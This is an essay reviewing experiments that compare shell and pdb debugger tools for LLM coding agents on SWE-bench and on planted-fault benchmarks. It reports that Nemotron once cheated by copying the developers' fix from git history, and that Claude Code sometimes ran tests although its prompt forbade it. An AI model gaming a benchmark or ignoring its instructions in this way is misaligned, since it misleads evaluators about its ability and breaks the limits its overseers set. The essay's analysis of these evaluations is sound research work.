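Magnuson and colleagues built two agents with the same model, prompts, sandbox, limits, and tools for searching, editing and running tests. The shell agent can also run any command. The pdb agent has no shell, but it gets a debugger session that stays open between calls and a restricted way to run Python scripts for setup. Each agent has up to 500 turns, in ten stretches of 50. After each stretch, the scaffold summarises the agent's progress, and the agent continues with its edits in place and a context that is fresh apart from the summary.

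The one deliberate difference between the two agents is that the pdb agent's editing tool is locked at the start of each stretch until one debugger command has succeeded, as in Debug2Fix. Magnuson and colleagues added the lock because, in early trials, the pdb agent often edited files without looking at the program's state, then alternated between failing tests and new guesses until its turns ran out. The shell agent's prompt only asks it to look before it edits. The lock reduced the blind edits, so it probably helped the pdb agent more than it hurt.

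Both agents ran three times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two open-weight models, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. A third agent had both the shell and pdb, without the lock. The table shows the average resolve rates, with standard deviations where reported.

| Model | Shell only | pdb only | Shell and pdb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56.7% (± 1.2) | 49.6% (± 1.4) | 58.1% |
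| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7% (± 0.6) | 40.3% (± 0.8) | 57.9% |

With pdb instead of a shell, Nemotron solved about 35 fewer tasks per run and GPT-OSS solved 82 fewer. Both gaps are far too large to be due to chance. GPT-OSS also used about twice as many tokens per solved task with pdb, while Nemotron used a similar number with either tool.

The agent with both tools scored 1.4 and 1.2 points higher than the shell agent. Three runs aren't enough to establish a gain that small, so pdb may add a little or nothing, as in Debug2Fix. Since adding pdb didn't lower the score when the agent kept its shell, the pdb-only agent must have lost those tasks mainly because it had no shell.

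In an early run, Nemotron used the shell to search the project's git history, found the developers' fix and applied it. Magnuson and colleagues then deleted the later history and added a guard against git commands. Without these changes, the comparison would have favoured the shell for a reason unrelated to debugging, because an agent without a shell would have found it much harder to cheat this way.

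As in *debug-gym*, the agents could run the tests that their patches had to pass, so their scores aren't comparable with those on the public leaderboard. The visible tests probably also reduce any advantage of having a debugger, because a failing test with a traceback is often enough to find a bug. But they also help the pdb agent by giving it something to run up to a breakpoint.

The result covers only Python and plain pdb with one command per call, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from better interfaces such as ADI or InspectWare. The models tested have also probably had much more practice with shells than with debuggers. Most of the bugs are small. The developers' fixes touch three or more files in only 22 of the 500 tasks, and change more than 100 lines in only eight. The gap between shell and pdb showed no consistent trend as the fixes grew. It disappeared in the eight tasks with the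 longest fixes, but that is too few to support a conclusion.

### Do the two agents solve different bugs?

Even with a lower average, the pdb agent could be useful if it solves bugs that the shell agent misses. It could then make sense to run both and keep whichever patch works. The right comparison is one run of each agent against two runs of the shell agent, since both options use two attempts.

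The standard measure for repeated runs of one agent is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs solves a task. Suppose an agent has solved a task in *c* of *n* runs. If we pick *k* of those runs at random, they all fail only if they all come from the *n* − *c* failures. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, this gives

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

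Magnuson and colleagues extend this to different agents with a measure they call pass_X@*k*, which takes one run from each of *k* agents. A random run of agent *m* fails with probability (*n* − *c*ₘ)/*n*. The agents' runs are independent, so the chance that all of them fail is the product of these fractions. For a pair consisting of one shell run and one pdb run, this gives

pass_X@2 = 1 − (*n* − *c*_shell)(*n* − *c*_pdb) / *n*²

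If the shell agent solved a task in two of its three runs and the pdb agent solved it in one of three, there are nine ways to pair a shell run with a pdb run. In two of these pairs, the one failed shell run is matched with a failed pdb run, so the mixed pair scores 1 − (1 × 2)/9 = 7/9. Two shell runs score 1, because any two of the three include a success, and two pdb runs score 2/3.

Using the product formula for two runs of the same agent would sometimes pair a failed run with itself, giving the shell agent 8/9 here instead of 1. Magnuson and colleagues prove that their measure is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment would equal the true probability. This follows because (*n* − *c*)/*n* equals, on average, an agent's true chance of failing, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages.

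These are the averages over all 500 tasks:

| Model | Two shell runs | One shell, one pdb | Two pdb runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 62.7% | 60.3% | 55.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.7% | 60.0% | 47.8% |

One shell run with Nemotron solves 56.7% of the tasks. A second shell run adds 6.0 points (30 tasks), while a pdb run adds only 3.6 points (18 tasks). With GPT-OSS, the second shell run adds 40 tasks and the pdb run about 17.

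Let *s* and *p* be the shell agent's and the pdb agent's chances of failing a given task. Two shell runs both fail with probability *s*², and the mixed pair fails with probability *s* × *p*. The mixed pair's chance of failing is lower by *s*(*s* − *p*), which is positive only if the pdb agent fails less often on that task. To win across a whole benchmark, the mixed pair needs enough tasks that the shell agent usually misses and the pdb agent usually solves.

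For example, suppose the shell agent solves one bug 20% of the time and the pdb agent solves it 60% of the time, and a second bug has these rates reversed. Two shell runs would together solve an average of 1.20 of the two bugs (36% plus 84%), and a mixed pair would solve 1.36 (68% each). So if shells and debuggers suited different bugs, this measure would show it. In the experiment, the mixed pair solved fewer bugs than two shell runs with both models, however many stretches the agents had.

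Pairing a run of the shell-only agent with a run of the agent that had both tools gave 65.6% with Nemotron and 66.3% with GPT-OSS, about one percentage point better than pairing two runs of the same agent. Magnuson and colleagues take this to mean that the two agents are nearly equal rather than that they have different strengths, which seems right given the small margin.

### What the single-run pilot had suggested

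Before this experiment, Magnuson and colleagues had run four agents once each on the same 500 tasks. Two were modelled on Debug2Fix. One replaced direct access to pdb with a debugging subagent, and the other also used a second subagent for editing.

| Agent | Nemotron-3-Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | 278 (55.6%) | 292 (58.4%) |
| pdb | 285 (57.0%) | 261 (52.2%) |
| Debugging subagent | 262 (52.4%) | 269 (53.8%) |
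| Debugging and editing subagents | 276 (55.2%) | 265 (53.0%) |

Pdb did slightly better than the shell with Nemotron, but not with the other model. Neither subagent version beat the shell with either model, which is weak evidence against Debug2Fix's approach. However, gaps of three to five points between single runs can be partly luck.

Each agent also solved a few tasks that the other three missed, but this is weak evidence of specialisation, because two runs of the same agent also solve different tasks. In the main experiment, two runs of the shell agent disagreed on about 12% of tasks with Nemotron and 16% with GPT-OSS, so each run would seem to have 30 or 40 tasks that only it can solve. When Magnuson and colleagues pooled three runs of each agent, the number of tasks that only the pdb agent solved fell a lot. They raise the same doubt about the 33 bugs that InspectCoder repaired but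 none of four systems without a debugger did.

Luck doesn't seem to fully explain the pilot's results, though. The pdb agent's score fell from 57.0% in the pilot to 49.6% in the main experiment with Nemotron, and from 52.2% to 40.3% with GPT-OSS, and its standard deviations in the main experiment were only 1.4 and 0.8 points. Something in the pdb agent or its environment probably changed between the two experiments. If so, scaffold details can change the pdb agent's score by about as much as the gap between pdb and the shell, so I would be cautious about the exact size of that gap.

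### What running code is worth

Both of Magnuson and colleagues' agents could run the tests, so their experiment doesn't measure how much running code helps. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Run or Not to Run* by giving three agents the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 of Verified, under rules that ranged from no execution to unlimited execution. Under the strictest rule, the prompt forbade running tests or project scripts, and the project's dependencies were missing, but the agents could still read and search the code.

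Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 127 of the 200 tasks under the strictest rule and 131 with unlimited execution. Codex with GPT-5.2 solved 147 and 148. The average gap was 1.25 percentage points. Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens when it couldn't run code.

Lin and colleagues give two reasons why execution helped so little. The agents edited the right file more than 95% of the time even without it, so it could barely improve bug localisation. When these agents failed despite running code, their patches had passed their own tests in 81% to 100% of cases. The agents had misunderstood what the fix should do, and running the wrong test didn't reveal that.

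These results have weaknesses too. Claude Code sometimes ran tests despite the prompt, and when Lin and colleagues blocked the commands outright on the Verified tasks, it solved 63 instead of 67. With one run and 100 tasks per setting, a real difference of a few points could easily be missed. The models may also remember some of the fixes, and an agent that remembers the fix doesn't need to run anything. To check this, Lin and colleagues tested an older open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whose training data ends before Verified was released. It solved about 10% of the tasks with or without execution. But Verified is a selection from a benchmark that was already public in 2023, so the model could still have seen the fixes.

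If running code adds only a few points on these benchmarks, a debugger can't add much either, since it is one way of running code. That would also make missing information a less likely explanation for the pdb agent's losses of 7 and 16 points, because that agent could run the tests and inspect any variable. More likely, the models used pdb clumsily, or the shell helped them in ways other than running code. The two experiments used different models, so this is only a guess.

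### Finding 610 planted faults

A resolve rate combines finding a bug with fixing it. Daxerer and colleagues measured only bug localisation, and they planted the faults themselves so that no model could have seen them. They started with 150 Python solutions to LeetCode puzzles, each with a description and a test suite, and made each faulty program by changing one expression on one line. The change was an off-by-one number, a wrong arithmetic operator, a wrong comparison or negation, a wrong variable, or a constant in place of a returned value. They kept a change only if it made at least one test fail, which left 610 faulty programs based on 144 of the solutions.

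They then rewrote each program in five ways that don't alter its behaviour:

- renaming the variables to single letters
- disguising constants and splitting up expressions
- restructuring loops and conditions
- adding dead code and distracting comments
- a long mixture of all of these

A rewritten program counted only if it failed at the same assertion as before and undoing the planted change fixed it. This left 3,022 programs.

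The agent received the puzzle's description and the faulty program, and had to name the faulty line. It didn't see the tests. In one setting it had no tools. In another it could run execution probes and use a debugger with breakpoints and stepping if it wanted to. In the third it had the same tools, and two extra sentences in the prompt told it to gather evidence with them before deciding. Three models (OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8) attempted every program twice in each setting, for a total of 65,376 runs. These are the results on the rewritten programs:

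| Model | Correct, no tools | Correct, optional tools | Correct, encouraged tools | Runs that used the debugger when optional | Tokens, encouraged vs no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.2% | 18.4 times |
| Luna 6 | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 0.3% | 27.0 times |
| Qwen 3.8 | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 6.2% | 14.7 times |

The models found nearly every fault by reading the code. Encouraging them to use the tools removed 63% of Luna's remaining errors and 61% of Qwen's, but there were few errors to remove. On the original programs, which the models found easier, Luna gained 0.7 points and Qwen gained 0.3, though Qwen's gain could be due to chance.

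The price rose by a factor of 3.4 to 5.0, less than the number of tokens, because of prompt caching. For Luna, 1,000 runs cost $1.60 instead of $0.32 and produced about 21 more correct answers. Sol without tools cost $3.41 per 1,000 runs and was more accurate than either of the other models with a debugger. It took about 5 seconds per program, compared with 47 for Luna with tool use encouraged and 350 for Qwen.

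When the tools were optional, Luna used none of them in 88% of runs. Sol and Qwen nearly always ran a probe, although Sol hardly needed one. Luna and Qwen still got most or all of the accuracy gain that they got with encouragement. Encouragement raised Luna's debugger use from 0.3% to 100% of runs, but its accuracy rose by only another 0.6 points. Qwen's debugger use rose from 6.2% to 41.7% of runs, with no further gain in accuracy.

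About half of Luna's gain from optional tools came from runs in which it didn't call any tool. The mention of tools in the prompt may have made the model reason differently in those runs, or the gain there may be due to chance. Either way, comparing agents with and without a tool doesn't measure only the effect of using the tool.

The encouraged setting also combines the debugger with the ability to run code, an instruction and extra model calls. Daxerer and colleagues point out that separating their effects would require another setting in which the agent can run code but has no debugger.

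The programs are also a poor test of what a debugger is for. The median correct solution has 8 lines for the easy puzzles and 19 for the hard ones. The description specifies exactly what the program should do, and the prompt states that there is one bug. The models have probably seen many solutions to these puzzles, so they may be able to compare the faulty program with one they remember. Reading the code would miss many more faults in a large repository with a vague bug report, and Daxerer and colleagues don't claim that their results extend to that setting.

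### Why double negations misled the models

Luna and Qwen lost accuracy mainly in the two kinds of rewriting that restructured loops and conditions. These put double negations around conditions, which changes nothing, since `not (not x)` is true exactly when `x` is. This invented example counts the scores that reach a cutoff:

```python
1  def count_high(scores, cutoff):
2      count = 1
3      for s in scores:
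4          if not (not (s >= cutoff)):
5              count += 1
6      return count
```

The planted fault is on line 2, where `count` should start at 0. But line 4 looks stranger, and a model that knows someone has planted a bug may well choose it. That guess is reasonable, because some of the real planted faults added or removed a negation.

Daxerer and colleagues looked at the errors that Luna and Qwen made on these rewritten programs but not on the originals. In about 70% of them, the model blamed a condition with a double negation, although such conditions make up less than 8% of the lines. Renaming variables and adding dead code changed accuracy by at most a point, even though the added code and comments made the programs about five times as long.

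A single call, `count_high([], 5)`, returns 1 even though line 4 never runs when the list is empty, so the fault must be elsewhere. This explains why access to tools closed nearly all of the gap between the rewritten and the original programs. Part of the measured benefit therefore came from clearing up a confusion that the experimenters had created with conditions developers rarely write.

### Localising bugs with print statements

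The agents in this experiment got most of the benefit by running the program rather than stepping through it. PingFL, an earlier system, relies entirely on running the program. *Let the Code Speak* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of its agents reads the methods that a failing test executes and picks a suspicious one. A second agent then inserts print statements into that method, reruns the test and reports whether the output fits the suspicion. The second agent works on a copy of the project and can do this up to five times, starting from the original code each time.

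In one example, a tool that shortens JavaScript programs incorrectly turned the text `"1"` into the number 1 and then added 3 and 4. The model suspected `tryFoldAdd`, the method that combines additions. A print statement there showed that the variable `mayBeString` was false, although one of the values was text. The mistake was therefore in the method that `tryFoldAdd` calls to compute `mayBeString`. A breakpoint on the same line would have given the same information.

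PingFL ranked a faulty method first for 450 of 812 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. Without its print-debugging agent, it did so for 341 bugs, and the best competing system based on a language model did so for 319. PingFL cost $0.23 per bug on average, including $0.07 for print debugging.

The gain of 109 bugs, or 13 percentage points, is much larger than anything in Daxerer and colleagues' experiment. PingFL was tested on real projects instead of short puzzles and with much weaker models (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo), so there was more room for improvement. But removing the second agent also removes a second check of the suspected method. Qin and colleagues didn't test a version in which that agent reviews the method without running anything, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the printed values.
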